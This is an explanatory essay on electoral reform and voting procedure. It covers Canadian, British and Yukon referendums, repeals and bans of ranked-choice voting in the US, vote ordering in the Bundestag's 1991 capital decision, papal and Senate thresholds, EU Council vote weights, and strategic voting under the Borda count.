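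The referendum took place with the provincial election in May 2005. To pass, BC-STV needed 60% of the votes and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. It won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the votes. Carty had told assembly members that the government would have to introduce legislation if the proposal reached 60% but could also do so if it fell short. The government instead held another referendum in 2009, on the same system and with the same thresholds, and support dropped to 39.1%.

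By 2018 the New Democrats governed with the support of the Green Party, which wanted proportional representation. The cabinet chose the options after a public consultation, set a simple majority as the threshold and held the vote by post. Voters chose between plurality and proportional representation, and could separately rank three proportional systems: MMP and two newer designs that no country uses. Some details would have been decided only after the vote. Plurality won with 61.3% of the vote.

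### Other attempts at reform

Ontario copied British Columbia's method in 2006–07. A randomly chosen assembly of 103 citizens picked its own alternative and recommended MMP by 94 votes to 8. The provincial government set the same double threshold of 60% and held the referendum with the October 2007 election, less than five months after the assembly reported. MMP got 36.9% of the vote.

In the United Kingdom, two parties decided during coalition talks in 2010 which voting systems a referendum would offer. The Liberal Democrats wanted STV and the Conservatives wanted to keep plurality, so they agreed to let voters choose between plurality and ranked-choice voting, which was neither party's first choice. Neither system on the ballot was proportional, so voters who wanted proportional representation could not vote for it. Parliament required a simple majority and held the referendum alongside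 local and devolved elections in May 2011. Only 32.1% voted for the change.

In Canada, Justin Trudeau promised that the 2015 federal election would be the last under plurality. An all-party committee with an opposition majority recommended in December 2016 that the government design a proportional system and put it to a referendum. Trudeau's government abandoned reform two months later without holding a referendum, saying there was no consensus. The promise had not specified an alternative, a threshold or a date, so the government could decide for itself whether there was enough agreement.

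In 2024, a citizens' assembly of 38 people in the Canadian territory of Yukon recommended ranked-choice voting. The government put the proposal to a non-binding vote alongside the territorial election in November 2025, and 56.1% of voters supported it. Bürgerrat's *Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly* (2025) reports that the incoming premier, Currie Dixon, said afterwards that the change was wrong and the exercise a waste of money.

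| Vote | Who chose the alternative | Held with | Threshold | Support for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1993 | Voters in 1992, from four options | General election | Simple majority | 53.9% |
| British Columbia, 2005 | Citizens' assembly | Provincial election | 60%, and a majority in 60% of districts | 57.7% |
| Ontario, 2007 | Citizens' assembly | Provincial election | 60%, and a majority in 60% of districts | 36.9% |
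| British Columbia, 2009 | The 2004 assembly | Provincial election | 60%, and a majority in 60% of districts | 39.1% |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | Two governing parties | Local and devolved elections | Simple majority | 32.1% |
| British Columbia, 2018 | Cabinet | No election (postal vote) | Simple majority | 38.7% |
| Yukon, 2025 | Citizens' assembly | Territorial election | None (advisory) | 56.1% |

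### Which explanations hold up?

Seven votes are too few to rank the proposed explanations, especially since three of the votes come from one province. The votes also aren't independent, since Ontario borrowed its method from British Columbia. But a single case can show that a factor isn't enough to win a referendum, or that reformers can win without it.

A proposal clearly needs more than an independent body behind it to win. Ontario's assembly was as independent as British Columbia's, but its proposal lost badly. Between British Columbia's two votes on BC-STV, support fell by almost 19 points, although the proposal, the body that wrote it and the threshold stayed the same. All three proposals that won majorities began with an independent body, and both menus that politicians wrote failed, which is suggestive but rests on very few cases. An independent report also needs somebody to act on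 it. In 1998 a British commission under Roy Jenkins recommended a mixed system, but the Labour government never held the referendum it had promised. In New Zealand the commission's unanimous report helped campaigners mainly by giving them one clear proposal to rally around for six years.

Supporters of the assemblies often blame voters' ignorance for the defeats. Fred Cutler and colleagues found some evidence for this when they surveyed British Columbians during the 2005 campaign. Those who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, though they may have differed from other voters in other ways. But campaigning and information didn't always help reform. British Columbia gave both sides public money in 2009, and support was much lower than in 2005. In New Zealand, a neutral panel's surveys found that voters in 1993 knew roughly as much about MMP as about plurality, yet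 support had fallen during the campaign. *Policy Options* adds that New Zealanders later judged MMP mainly by how they felt about recent governments, whether or not they understood the system.

The threshold blocked reform in only one of these votes. In British Columbia in 2005, a majority voted for change, which would have been enough under New Zealand's rule. New Zealand would have kept plurality if it had used British Columbia's threshold. Reform failed to reach even half the vote in Ontario in 2007, Britain in 2011, and British Columbia in 2009 and 2018.

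People who favour supermajority thresholds argue that a passing majority should not rewrite lasting rules. The collapse in support for BC-STV by 2009 seems to strengthen their case, but New Zealand's experience weakens it. New Zealanders adopted MMP by a smaller majority than BC-STV had first won, and support for it then collapsed too, but by 2011 it was more popular than when they adopted it. British Columbians never used BC-STV, so nobody can tell whether support for it would also have recovered.

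A referendum's legal force can matter as much as the size of the majority. New Zealand's law took effect automatically, while Yukon's vote left the decision to a party that had long opposed the change. A campaigner quoted in Mehr Demokratie's *Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly* points out that more people voted for the reform than for that party's candidates on the same day. So opposition from a leading party does not always defeat a proposal at the ballot box. In New Zealand it may even have helped the proposal, since politicians who defended plurality in 1992 tended to increase support for change. Opposition probably did more damage in Britain, where the Conservatives campaigned for a No vote and Labour was divided, and in British Columbia in 2018, where the Liberals opposed reform.

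The order of the questions probably helped New Zealand's reformers. Voters could first express general discontent, then choose among specific systems, and finally compare one of them with the existing system. The 31-point drop between the vote for change in 1992 and the vote for MMP in 1993 suggests that many people who disliked the old system still preferred it to MMP. Turnout was much higher in 1993, though, so the two results come from different groups of voters. British Columbia also separated the general question from the choice of system in 2018, but the general question was decisive, and voters had to answer it without knowing which proportional system they would get.

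Earlier election results, which have little to do with procedure, may also explain the reformers' successes in New Zealand and British Columbia. In both places, the party with the most votes had lost an election, and British Columbia's 2001 election then left the opposition with two seats. Such results give even supporters of a large party a reason to doubt the system. British Columbia had had a more normal election by 2009, which may help to explain why the same proposal no longer appealed. The dates fit this explanation, but it is easy to find a grievance after the fact, and New Zealand didn't change its system until 12 years after the second election in which the party with the most votes lost.

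### Britain's new commission

Britain is about to try again with a National Commission on Electoral Reform, which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in September 2026. It would report before the next general election. According to *Why we need a National Commission on UK electoral reform* (Icoz, 2026), Labour plans to fight that election on a promise to change the voting system. Labour won 63% of the seats in 2024 with 33.7% of the vote. A projection in September 2025 gave Reform UK 48% of the seats with 27% of the vote, and Icoz notes that the party has since dropped its support for proportional representation.

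*How will the national commission on electoral reform work?* (Platts, 2026) reports that the government wants the commission to be as non-partisan as possible, but had not named a chair or members by 2 December. The APPG for Fair Elections (2026), in *The PM's National Commission announcement, and what has happened since then*, sets out four questions that a cross-party group of MPs has proposed for it. The commission would first choose criteria for a voting system, then judge plurality against them, then look for systems that might do better, and only then recommend one. New Zealand's Royal Commission worked in much the same order.

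## Why are newly adopted voting rules so often attacked or repealed?

Opponents of a new voting rule can usually repeal it by the same route reformers used to pass it, and after the first election they can point to a real result they dislike. In the United States, the current fight is mostly about ranked-choice voting, which Alaskans have voted on three times in six years.

### Alaska's first result

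Alaskans adopted their voting system in November 2020 by fewer than 4,000 votes out of 344,000. In the open primary, candidates of every party appear on one ballot and each voter picks one. The top four advance to a general election that uses ranked-choice voting. The same measure made political groups disclose where their money came from.

Alaska first used ranked-choice voting in August 2022, to fill a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. Two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, took 60% of the first choices between them, and the Democrat Mary Peltola took 40%. Begich had the fewest and was eliminated. Half of his ballots went to Palin, 29% went to Peltola and the rest ranked neither, so Peltola won by 51.5% to 48.5%. The rankings show that Begich would have won one-on-one against Palin easily and against Peltola by about five points, which makes him the Condorcet winner.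 Republicans could complain that their party had lost with 60% of the first choices, and that the count had eliminated the strongest candidate. The old system might not have helped them, though, because if they had nominated Palin in a party primary, she would have faced Peltola anyway.

IVN, an outlet that favours the reform, points out in *Alaska officials found even more voters want keep states nonpartisan election* that Alaska had used its new system only once when opponents announced a repeal campaign. In 2024 they lost by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230, a margin confirmed by a recount that the Alaska Republican Party requested. They tried again in 2026. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had attacked the system for years and that Elon Musk donated to the repeal effort.

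This time repeal lost by 54% to 46% in the final count (Huang 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*), after trailing by 53.5% to 46.5% on 13 November. Support for keeping the system rose by about four points. Alaskans may have got used to it, but 2026 was also a good year for Democrats, and fewer people voted than in 2024. Peltola did better in the Senate race than in the 2024 House race by a similar amount. The swing to the Democrats wasn't uniform, though, since Begich, who had unseated Peltola in 2024, held the House seat by almost the same margin as before.

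### The two Dan Sullivans

Peltola's opponents for the Senate in 2026 included the Republican incumbent, Dan S. Sullivan, and an unrelated retired teacher, Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. Election officials tried to keep the teacher off the primary ballot, but a state judge overruled them and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the ruling. In October *The New York Times* reported that operatives aligned with Peltola had helped recruit candidates who would weaken the senator. Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, reports that Peltola denied knowing about or joining any such effort, and that the teacher denied being an illegitimate candidate. The Democratic Party's Senate campaign committee also denied the allegations. State and federal authorities opened criminal investigations, and the state investigation was still open in late November.

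The open primary let the teacher reach the November ballot. The third-place candidate received only 2.5% of the vote. Fourth place went to Gerald Heikes, a Republican with 1%, who moved up after a Democrat withdrew under pressure from party leaders and others. Under party primaries, the teacher, who had filed as a Republican, would have had to beat the senator for the nomination or find another way onto the ballot.

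The ranked count made the trick less useful, because a voter who mistakenly put the teacher first instead of the senator could still help the senator by ranking both. But it couldn't help a voter who mistakenly marked only the teacher.

Peltola won just over half of the first choices, so the state did not need to transfer any ballots. Gooding (2026), in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, gives her lead over the senator as 12,521 votes. The teacher received fewer than 5,000. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, examined the rankings on the teacher's ballots. Hutchinson (2026), in *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, reports that 34% preferred Peltola to the senator, 23% preferred the senator, and 43% ranked neither. If most of these voters had picked the wrong Sullivan by mistake, the senator should have done much better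 in these rankings. But about 2,000 ballots ranked neither, and nobody can tell how many of those came from protest voters and how many from people who thought they had already voted for the senator. Those ballots were too few to change this result, but they might have mattered in a closer race. On 8 November, with many ballots still uncounted, Hanson (2026), in *Ranked-Choice Twist*, had Peltola ahead by only 637 votes.

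The Justice Department sued before the election to prevent a Peltola win caused by confusion between the two names. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 1 November, and the department dropped the case after the count. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) reports that on 24 November the senator accepted the certified result and expressed trust that the investigations would answer the remaining questions. A losing candidate can accept a result and still want a different voting rule for the next election.

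Trump and other opponents also say that ranking confuses people. Huang cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of Alaskan voters called it simple. That is some evidence against the claim, but people can find ranking simple without knowing what happens to a ballot that ranks only some of the candidates. In the 2026 House race, Begich beat the independent Bill Hill by about 7,400 votes in the final round. About 11,500 ballots had stopped counting just before that, when a Democrat was eliminated, many of whose remaining supporters had ranked neither finalist. Many of these voters may have disliked both. But if a good share of them didn't realise that their ballots would stop counting, the misunderstanding could have affected the result.

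### Burlington, Vermont

Burlington is the standard example of a ranked-choice election that went wrong. The city adopted the rule in 2005 and used it for the second time in the 2009 mayoral election, with these results:

| Candidate | First choices | Three candidates left | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt Wright (Republican) | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Bob Kiss (Progressive) | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
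| Andy Montroll (Democrat) | 2,063 | 2,554 | – |
| Dan Smith (independent) | 1,306 | – | – |

With three candidates left, Montroll had the fewest votes and was eliminated. Of his 2,554 ballots, 1,332 went to Kiss, 767 went to Wright and 455 ranked neither, so Kiss won. But Montroll would have beaten Kiss head-to-head by 4,064 to 3,476 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,664. He was the Condorcet winner but, like candidate B in the 100-ballot example, he lost because he was the second choice of many voters and the first choice of too few.

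Wright's supporters had a particular reason to feel cheated. Of the 3,294 ballots that Wright held with three candidates left, 1,510 ranked Montroll above Kiss. If 371 of those voters had put Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. By voting honestly for their favourite, they helped to elect the candidate they liked least of the three. Reformers often promise that ranked-choice voting lets people vote for their favourite without this risk.

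In March 2010 the city repealed the rule by 3,972 votes to 3,669. It went back to its earlier system, in which a candidate with 40% wins outright and otherwise the top two meet in a run-off. That system would not have elected Montroll either. Nobody had 40% of the first choices in 2009, so Wright and Kiss would have gone to a run-off, and judging by the rankings, Kiss would probably have won. The repeal vote did not offer voters a rule, such as Copeland's, that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one.

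This makes it doubtful that the odd result was the main reason for repeal. Two other causes fit the vote better. Repeal won in only two of the city's seven wards, both strongholds of Wright, who had led on first choices but lost. By then the Kiss administration was in trouble for putting millions of dollars of city money into a failing municipal telecoms company, and voters angry with the mayor could vote against the rule that had elected him. Burlington restored ranked-choice voting for council elections in 2021 and extended it to mayoral elections in 2023.

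### New York City, 1936–47

New York City voters repealed the single transferable vote even though it had worked much as its supporters had promised. In 1935 the Democrats won 62 of the 65 seats on the city's Board of Aldermen with about two thirds of the vote. The next year, after investigations into Democratic Party corruption, voters replaced the board with a council elected by the single transferable vote. In 1937 the Democrats won only half of the seats, and Republicans and several smaller parties also won seats. Adam Clayton Powell Jr. became the council's first Black member in 1941.

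Opponents tried to repeal the system in 1938 and 1940, and succeeded in 1947 by roughly three votes to two, after two Communists had won seats on a council of 23. The Cold War was starting, so the Communists' seats were easy to campaign against. The Democratic organisation had wanted its old majority back since long before any Communist won a seat, which suggests that it used the Communists mainly to argue for a repeal it already wanted. Republican leaders also backed repeal, which hurt their party badly. In 1949 the Democrats won 24 of the 25 seats with little more than half the vote, leaving one Republican.

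About two dozen American cities adopted the single transferable vote in the first half of the twentieth century. Only Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used it continuously since.

### When a state overrules a city

Voters in Burlington and New York repealed their new voting rules themselves, but in Fargo, North Dakota, the state government ended the new rule. Fargo voters adopted approval voting in 2018 with more than 60% in favor, partly because a candidate had won a crowded city commission race with only 22% of the vote. The city used the new rule in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The legislature passed a ban on approval and ranked-choice voting in 2023, but the governor vetoed it. A new governor signed a similar bill in April 2025, which ended approval voting in Fargo even though the city's voters had not turned against it.

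Memphis voters adopted ranked-choice voting in 2008 and voted against repealing it in 2018, but the city never used it. Local and state officials kept delaying it until Tennessee banned it in 2022.

By March 2026, 19 states had banned ranked-choice voting. The latest was Ohio, where the state constitution lets cities choose their own voting rules. Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* explains that under the new law a city may still adopt ranked-choice voting, but it then loses its payments from the state's local government fund. One supporter of the law argued that counties with older voting machines would most likely have to replace them. That is a fair reason not to make the state pay for a city's experiment, but withholding a city's whole share of the fund goes well beyond the cost of new machines.

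Party looks like a better explanation for these bans than resentment over a lost election. According to Ballotpedia, Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 17 of the 19 states when the bans passed, and both chambers in the other two, Kansas and Kentucky. Most of the states had never held a statewide election under the rule, so resentment over losing one can't explain most of the bans. Peltola's victory didn't start the movement either, since Tennessee and Florida passed their bans some months before it.

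### Is opposition a Republican position?

Reformers raised about $110 million for statewide campaigns on ranked-choice voting and open primaries in 2024, and lost nearly all of them. Nevada shows how early opposition can succeed. Its constitution requires voters to approve an amendment at two successive general elections, and a system that 53% had backed in 2022 got only 47% in 2024, so the state never used it. Six states voted on ranked-choice voting that November:

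| State | Question | Vote against ranked-choice voting | Trump's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Adopt | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Missouri | Ban | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| Oregon | Adopt | 57.7% | 41.0% |
| Colorado | Adopt | 53.5% | 43.1% |
| Nevada | Adopt | 53.0% | 50.6% |
| Alaska | Repeal | 49.9% | 54.5% |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.66, but with only six states, a correlation this large could easily arise by chance. It also depends on Idaho and Missouri. Among the other four states the correlation is negative, with the most opposition in Oregon and the least in Alaska. Missouri's ban was in the same amendment as a rule that only citizens may vote, so some of its support had nothing to do with ranking. State totals also can't show how individual Republicans and Democrats voted.

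Party leaders' behaviour suggests that they care about their own position as well as their ideology. Leading Democrats opposed the Nevada measure, and the Colorado Democratic Party opposed the measure in its state. In Washington, D.C., where Democrats win almost every election, the local party went to court to keep ranked-choice voting and semi-open primaries off the ballot. Democrats were doing well under the existing rules in all three places, as Republicans were in the states that banned ranked-choice voting.

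But a party's interests don't determine how people vote. In Washington, D.C., about 73% of voters backed the change their dominant party had tried to block. In Oregon, a legislature with a Democratic majority put ranked-choice voting on the ballot, and voters rejected it by 15 points.

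## How do committees and assemblies settle thresholds, weights and the order of votes?

The American fights were over rules that would apply to every later election, but an assembly sometimes settles the procedure for a single decision on the morning of the vote, and few outsiders notice. Its members may have to decide the order in which they vote on the options, the share of votes a proposal needs, or how much each member's vote counts, and any of these can change the result.

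### Bonn or Berlin

When Germany reunified in 1990, Berlin became the capital, but the parliament and government were still in Bonn. On 20 June 1991 the Bundestag, the lower house, had to decide where they should sit. Members had tabled five motions: to keep both in Bonn; to move both to Berlin; to move both to Berlin immediately; to have parliament in Berlin and the government in Bonn (the "consensus" motion); and to keep the two together, without naming a city.

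Bode, in *Die Hauptstadtfrage*, reports that the heads of the constitutional bodies and the leaders of the party groups agreed on a voting procedure in April. The Council of Elders, a group of senior members chaired by the Bundestag's president, drew up the order of the ballots. According to the Bundestag's official record, *Plenarprotokoll 12/34* (1991), the Council put the motion to separate parliament and government first and the motion to keep them together second. The other three motions would then share one ballot paper, with a run-off between the top two if none had a majority. This departure from the standing rules required a two-thirds majority. The president, Rita Süssmuth, asked whether members agreed and treated their assent as the required majority, without a count.

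The motion to split parliament and government between the two cities lost by 147 to 489, and the motion to keep them together lost by 288 to 340. Gregor Gysi then withdrew the motion for an immediate move to Berlin, because he expected members to vote tactically in a run-off once they had seen the first result. That left two options, and Berlin beat Bonn by 338 to 320.

The Council's order was unusual. German parliaments vote on competing proposals one at a time and stop as soon as one gets a majority. The economist Benny Moldovanu explains in *Abstimmungen im Bundestag und in der Weimarer Republik* (2019) that by custom the most extreme proposals come first. The custom began in Bavarian courts, where judges who disagreed about a prison sentence voted on the longest proposed sentence first and worked down until one got a majority.

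A 2008 vote on stem-cell research shows what the custom achieves. Members could ban the research, keep the existing limit of 40 cell lines, allow about 500, or remove all limits. They first rejected removing the limits, then rejected a ban, and then accepted 500 lines by 345 to 228. From the pattern of individual votes, Moldovanu infers how many members liked each option best:

| Option | Members who liked it best |
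|---|---|
| Ban | 115 |
| 40 lines | 97 |
| 500 lines | 211 |
| No limits | 116 |

If members' preferences followed this line, 500 lines was the Condorcet winner. It would have beaten 40 lines by 327 to 212, and no limits by 423 to 116. But if the Council had put it to a vote first and members had supported only their favourite, it would have lost by 211 to 328. Moldovanu and Andreas Kleiner proved that when preferences follow a line, voting on the extreme options first elects the Condorcet winner. With that order, members also have no reason to vote insincerely as long as the others are sincere, whatever they believe about the others' preferences.

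In 1991, separating parliament from government looked like the middle option, so the custom would have put it to a vote last. But many members thought it was the worst of the three. Rudolf Dreßler, who voted for Bonn, called the idea absurd. The custom gives little guidance when members disagree about which options are extreme.

Members voted by name, so the published lists show part of how each ranked the options. *The Fatal Vote*, a 1993 article by the economist Wolfgang Leininger, examined how the procedure affected the outcome. According to the lists, 30 of the 147 members who voted for the split later voted for Bonn and at least 110 voted for Berlin. If the split was the first choice of all 147, about 290 members liked Bonn best and about 225 liked Berlin best. Bonn would then have won under plurality, while ranked-choice voting would have eliminated the split and elected Berlin.

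This count probably overstates Bonn's lead. Four of the eleven named sponsors of the Berlin motion also voted for the split, so some of the split's supporters must have liked Berlin best. About 65 such members would have been enough to put Berlin ahead under plurality too.

Berlin was probably also the Condorcet winner. It beat Bonn directly, and about 140 of the members who had voted to keep parliament and government together then voted for Bonn. If those 140 preferred a move to Berlin over a split, Berlin would have beaten the split by about 365 to 295.

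A different order of votes might have kept the government in Bonn. Von Negenborn (2025), in *Von der Vielfalt zur Einigung*, argues that if the Berlin motion had come first, supporters of Bonn and of the split would probably have rejected it together. The lists fit this argument, since only about 225 members seem to have liked Berlin best. To beat the split, Bonn would then have needed only about 40 votes from Berlin's supporters, many of whom opposed separating parliament from government.

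But members who liked the split best and Berlin second could have predicted this and voted for Berlin straight away. Moldovanu notes that when voters know one another's preferences and vote strategically, the Condorcet winner wins in any order. So the order matters most when members vote sincerely or can't predict each other's votes, and in 1991 nobody could be sure of the result, which was decided by 18 votes.

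There is little sign that the Council rigged the order. Süssmuth, who chaired it, voted for Bonn, which lost. The parliament's research service notes that the decision also divided the work between the two cities and promised Bonn compensation (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2016).

Members can also challenge the Council's order of votes. In 1919, when the National Assembly was choosing a flag for the Weimar Republic, some members objected to the order, and the Assembly had to vote on their objection first. The US Congress leaves less room for such arguments because it always puts the status quo in the last vote, however extreme the status quo is.

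### Two thirds of the cardinals

The Catholic Church has required a two-thirds majority to elect a pope since 1179, with small variations. Twenty years earlier, a disputed election had produced two rival popes. Under a two-thirds rule, the losing side is at most half the size of the winning side, which makes it harder for a rival to claim the office. The rule also lets a minority block everyone else. After Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals took almost three years to choose a successor.

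In 1996 John Paul II added a way out of such a deadlock. After about 33 unsuccessful ballots over some 12 days, an absolute majority of the cardinals could lower the threshold for electing the pope to an absolute majority for the remaining ballots. They could also limit the choice to the two leading candidates.

This changed the cardinals' incentives from the first ballot. The 2005 conclave had 115 electors, so a candidate needed 77 votes and any 39 cardinals could normally block one. But 58 cardinals who agreed on a candidate could now keep voting for him for 12 days, then change the threshold and elect him on their own. They therefore had little reason to look for a candidate the others liked better. The other 57 could delay the result but not prevent it, so they had less reason to hold out.

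The conclave elected Joseph Ratzinger, who became Benedict XVI, on the fourth ballot. Later that year the Italian journalist Lucio Brunelli published what was said to be a cardinal's diary of the voting. According to the diary, Ratzinger had 65 votes on the second ballot, already more than half. On the third, he had 72 and Jorge Bergoglio had 40, one more than needed to block him. On the fourth, Ratzinger rose to 84 and Bergoglio fell to 26. The 1996 rule may have persuaded some of Bergoglio's supporters to give up, but they may equally have wanted to avoid a long and divisive conclave.

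Benedict abolished the exception in 2007. If the cardinals reach the same point now, they must choose between the two leading candidates, who cannot vote, and the winner still needs two thirds. A majority can no longer wait for a lower threshold, but just over a third of the voters can again block the election indefinitely. The stricter rule has not caused a deadlock. In May 2025, 133 cardinals elected Leo XIV on the fourth ballot, when 89 votes were needed.

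### The US Senate

A pope can change the conclave's voting threshold on his own. In the US Senate, the written rules require 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on a nomination or a bill, and two thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the rules themselves. A simple majority can still get around the 60-vote threshold without changing the written rules, because it can decide what they mean.

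To use this method, a senator claims that a majority is enough, although the text says otherwise. The presiding officer rejects the claim, and the senator appeals to the full Senate. A simple majority can then overturn the ruling, setting a precedent that binds the Senate. The text does not change, but senators stop applying it to the cases that the precedent covers.

In 2013, Republicans in the US Senate were blocking President Obama's nominees to an important appeals court. On 21 November, the Democrats, who held 55 seats, lowered the threshold for ending debate to a simple majority for all nominations except those to the Supreme Court, by a vote of 52 to 48. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, warned the Democrats that they would regret it.

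The exception for the Supreme Court lasted until April 2017. Neil Gorsuch, President Trump's first nominee to the court, had 55 votes for ending debate, five short of the 60 needed. Republicans used the same method to remove the exception, again by 52 to 48, and the Senate confirmed Gorsuch by 54 to 45. None of the three justices Trump appointed in his first term got 60 votes. The earlier change had helped Democrats for a time, because they used it to fill many judgeships before they lost the Senate.

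After 2017 the minority could still slow nominations by insisting on a separate debate and vote for each nominee. In 2025 Democrats did this to almost all of Trump's civilian nominees. On 11 September Republicans voted 53 to 45 to let the Senate consider many executive nominees together, though not judges or members of the cabinet. A week later the Senate confirmed 48 nominees in one vote, and on 7 October it confirmed 107 in another.

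Voting on nominees as a group can change the outcome as well as the speed. A senator who objects to one nominee has to accept that person or reject the whole list. Suppose a list has three nominees, and 53 of the 100 senators form the majority. In the majority, 15 senators oppose only the first nominee, 15 oppose only the second, and 15 oppose only the third. The other 47 senators oppose all three. Each nominee would lose a separate vote by 38 to 62, but the list could pass by 53 to 47 if the 45 majority senators with one objection would each rather accept that nominee than lose the other two.

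Senators have so far been more careful with the threshold for bills. In January 2022 two Democrats joined the Republicans to defeat an exception for voting-rights legislation by 52 to 48. In late 2025 Trump urged Republicans to abolish the threshold, and their leader, John Thune, refused. A party that expects to lose its majority has a reason to keep a rule that protects the minority party. But this restraint depends on the senators, because the written two-thirds requirement does not make the 60-vote threshold self-stable.

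### Votes in the Council of the European Union

Each senator has one vote, but in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, governments have argued for decades about how much each country's vote should count. Many international bodies, including some that ballot their members on technical standards, avoid this argument by giving every country one vote. In the Council, that rule would give Malta as much weight as Germany, which has more than 150 times as many people.

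A country's influence can differ from its share of the votes. In 1958 the Council's six members had 17 votes: four each for France, Germany and Italy, two each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and one for Luxembourg. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes, so it had no influence on these decisions. With a threshold of 11, Luxembourg would have been decisive whenever the others cast exactly 10 votes in favour.

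In 1946, the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed that a country's influence should grow with the square root of its population, so that all citizens have equal influence. Suppose each country's representative votes as the majority of its citizens wish. A citizen then affects the final decision only if their vote tips the national majority and the country's vote tips the result in the Council. If n citizens each vote yes or no as if by tossing a coin, the chance that one of them tips the national majority is about √(2/πn). That is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters, and 1 in 2,500 with four million. Citizens of the larger country are half as likely to tip their national vote, so their country needs twice as much influence in the Council to make up for it.

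The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, did not follow Penrose's rule. It gave 29 votes to Germany and 27 to Poland, which joined the EU in 2004. With 27 member states, a proposal needed 255 of 345 votes and a majority of the states, and any government could ask for a check that the supporters represented 62% of the EU's population. A draft constitution would then have dropped the weights and required a majority of the states representing at least 60% of the population. Poland and Spain resisted, and the negotiations broke down at a summit in December 2003.

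Governments raised the two thresholds to 55% and 65% in 2004, but French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution the next year. When governments reopened negotiations in 2007, Poland campaigned for weights based on square roots. Two mathematicians in Kraków, Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, had worked out a version with a threshold of about 62%, at which each country's influence would closely match its weight. These were the two countries' shares under each system, using populations from 2007:

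| Basis for weights | Germany | Poland | Germany's share divided by Poland's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice votes | 8.4% | 7.8% | 1.1 |
| Square root of population | 9.4% | 6.4% | 1.5 |
| Population | 16.6% | 7.7% | 2.2 |

Moving from the Nice Treaty's voting weights to a pure population count would have left Poland's share about the same but doubled Germany's. Weights based on the square root of population would have given Poland a smaller share than either system, but kept Germany's close to its Nice level. Poland's prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, argued that his country would have had 66 million people without the Second World War. His government had a clear interest in limiting Germany's lead, but none of this makes Penrose's argument for the square root wrong.

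A better objection is that votes within a country are not independent like coin tosses. Citizens share news, parties and interests, so their votes tend to move together, and large countries have fewer near-ties than Penrose assumed. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested this on American and European elections and found that a voter's chance of being decisive is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate, rather than to its square root. If so, giving citizens equal influence requires voting weights much closer to proportional to population, as Germany wanted.

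In June 2007 the other governments rejected Poland's proposal to weight votes by the square root of population, but let Poland delay the new voting rule. Since November 2014, a proposal from the Commission has needed the support of 55% of the states, now 15 of 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Until March 2017, any government could still demand a count under the Nice rules. A minority that blocks a law on population grounds must include at least four states, so three large countries cannot block one alone.

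### Who could foresee the winners?

The EU's governments could use their population figures to calculate what each formula would give them, and the Senate's majorities knew which nominees they wanted to confirm. In both cases, the argument about the rule was largely about who would win. The two arguments ended differently because every EU government had to agree to a new treaty, whereas 52 senators could impose their choice on the other 48. Poland could therefore win a delay even though the other governments rejected its formula.

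The other two cases involved more uncertainty. The Council of Elders knew the main camps, but nobody knew how many members would support each city or what they would do if their favourite lost. John Paul II changed the threshold nine years before a conclave used it, so he could not know who the candidates would be. But he had appointed all but two of the 115 cardinals who voted in 2005, which gave him some influence over which side would have a majority.

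Uncertainty made these rules harder to choose for partisan reasons, but it did not make them good. The 1996 change undermined the two-thirds requirement no matter who the candidates were, and Benedict could restore the requirement without hurting anyone known to benefit from the change. But a Senate majority that restored the 60-vote threshold would be the first to lose nominees to it.

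## How have prizes, contests and online communities changed rules after manipulation?

Papal conclaves are years apart, but a learned society or an annual prize uses its rule repeatedly, so its voters have time to learn how to exploit it. These voters usually also know who the strong candidates are and what the other voters think of them.

### The French Academy of Sciences

Borda belonged to the French Academy of Sciences, whose members were among the first to use his points method. Historians date its adoption to the mid-1790s. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, says the new National Institute took it up in 1795, when it replaced the royal academies, on the advice of the statesman Pierre Daunou. Stefansson (1991), in *Borda's method applied*, says it was in use from 1796 to 1803. In the popular account, repeated in Electowiki's *Borda count*, the Academy adopted it in 1784 and Napoleon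 ended its use in 1800. The year 1784 may come from Borda's paper. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, shows from the minutes that Borda read it to the Academy that July.

Daunou, quoted in the University of Fribourg's *La pensée politique francophone*, reported that some electors soon began deliberately ranking their favourite's most dangerous rivals last. Suppose 13 electors rank three candidates ABC and 8 rank them BAC. A wins the Borda count by 34 points to B's 29. If the eight move A below C, A drops to 26 points and B wins, although 13 of the 21 electors prefer A. B's supporters could get the same result without lying by nominating a candidate C who resembled B but was slightly worse, because the eight would then honestly rank the candidates BCA.

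When both sides use the trick, a weak candidate can win. If 10 electors vote ACB, 10 vote BCA and one votes CAB, C wins with 22 points to A's 21 and B's 20, even though only one of the 21 electors ranked C first. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who also belonged to the Academy, objected to this advantage for mediocre candidates. Laplace (1814) added in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that the societies that had tried the method gave it up. Borda reportedly replied to such complaints that the scheme was "intended only for honest men".

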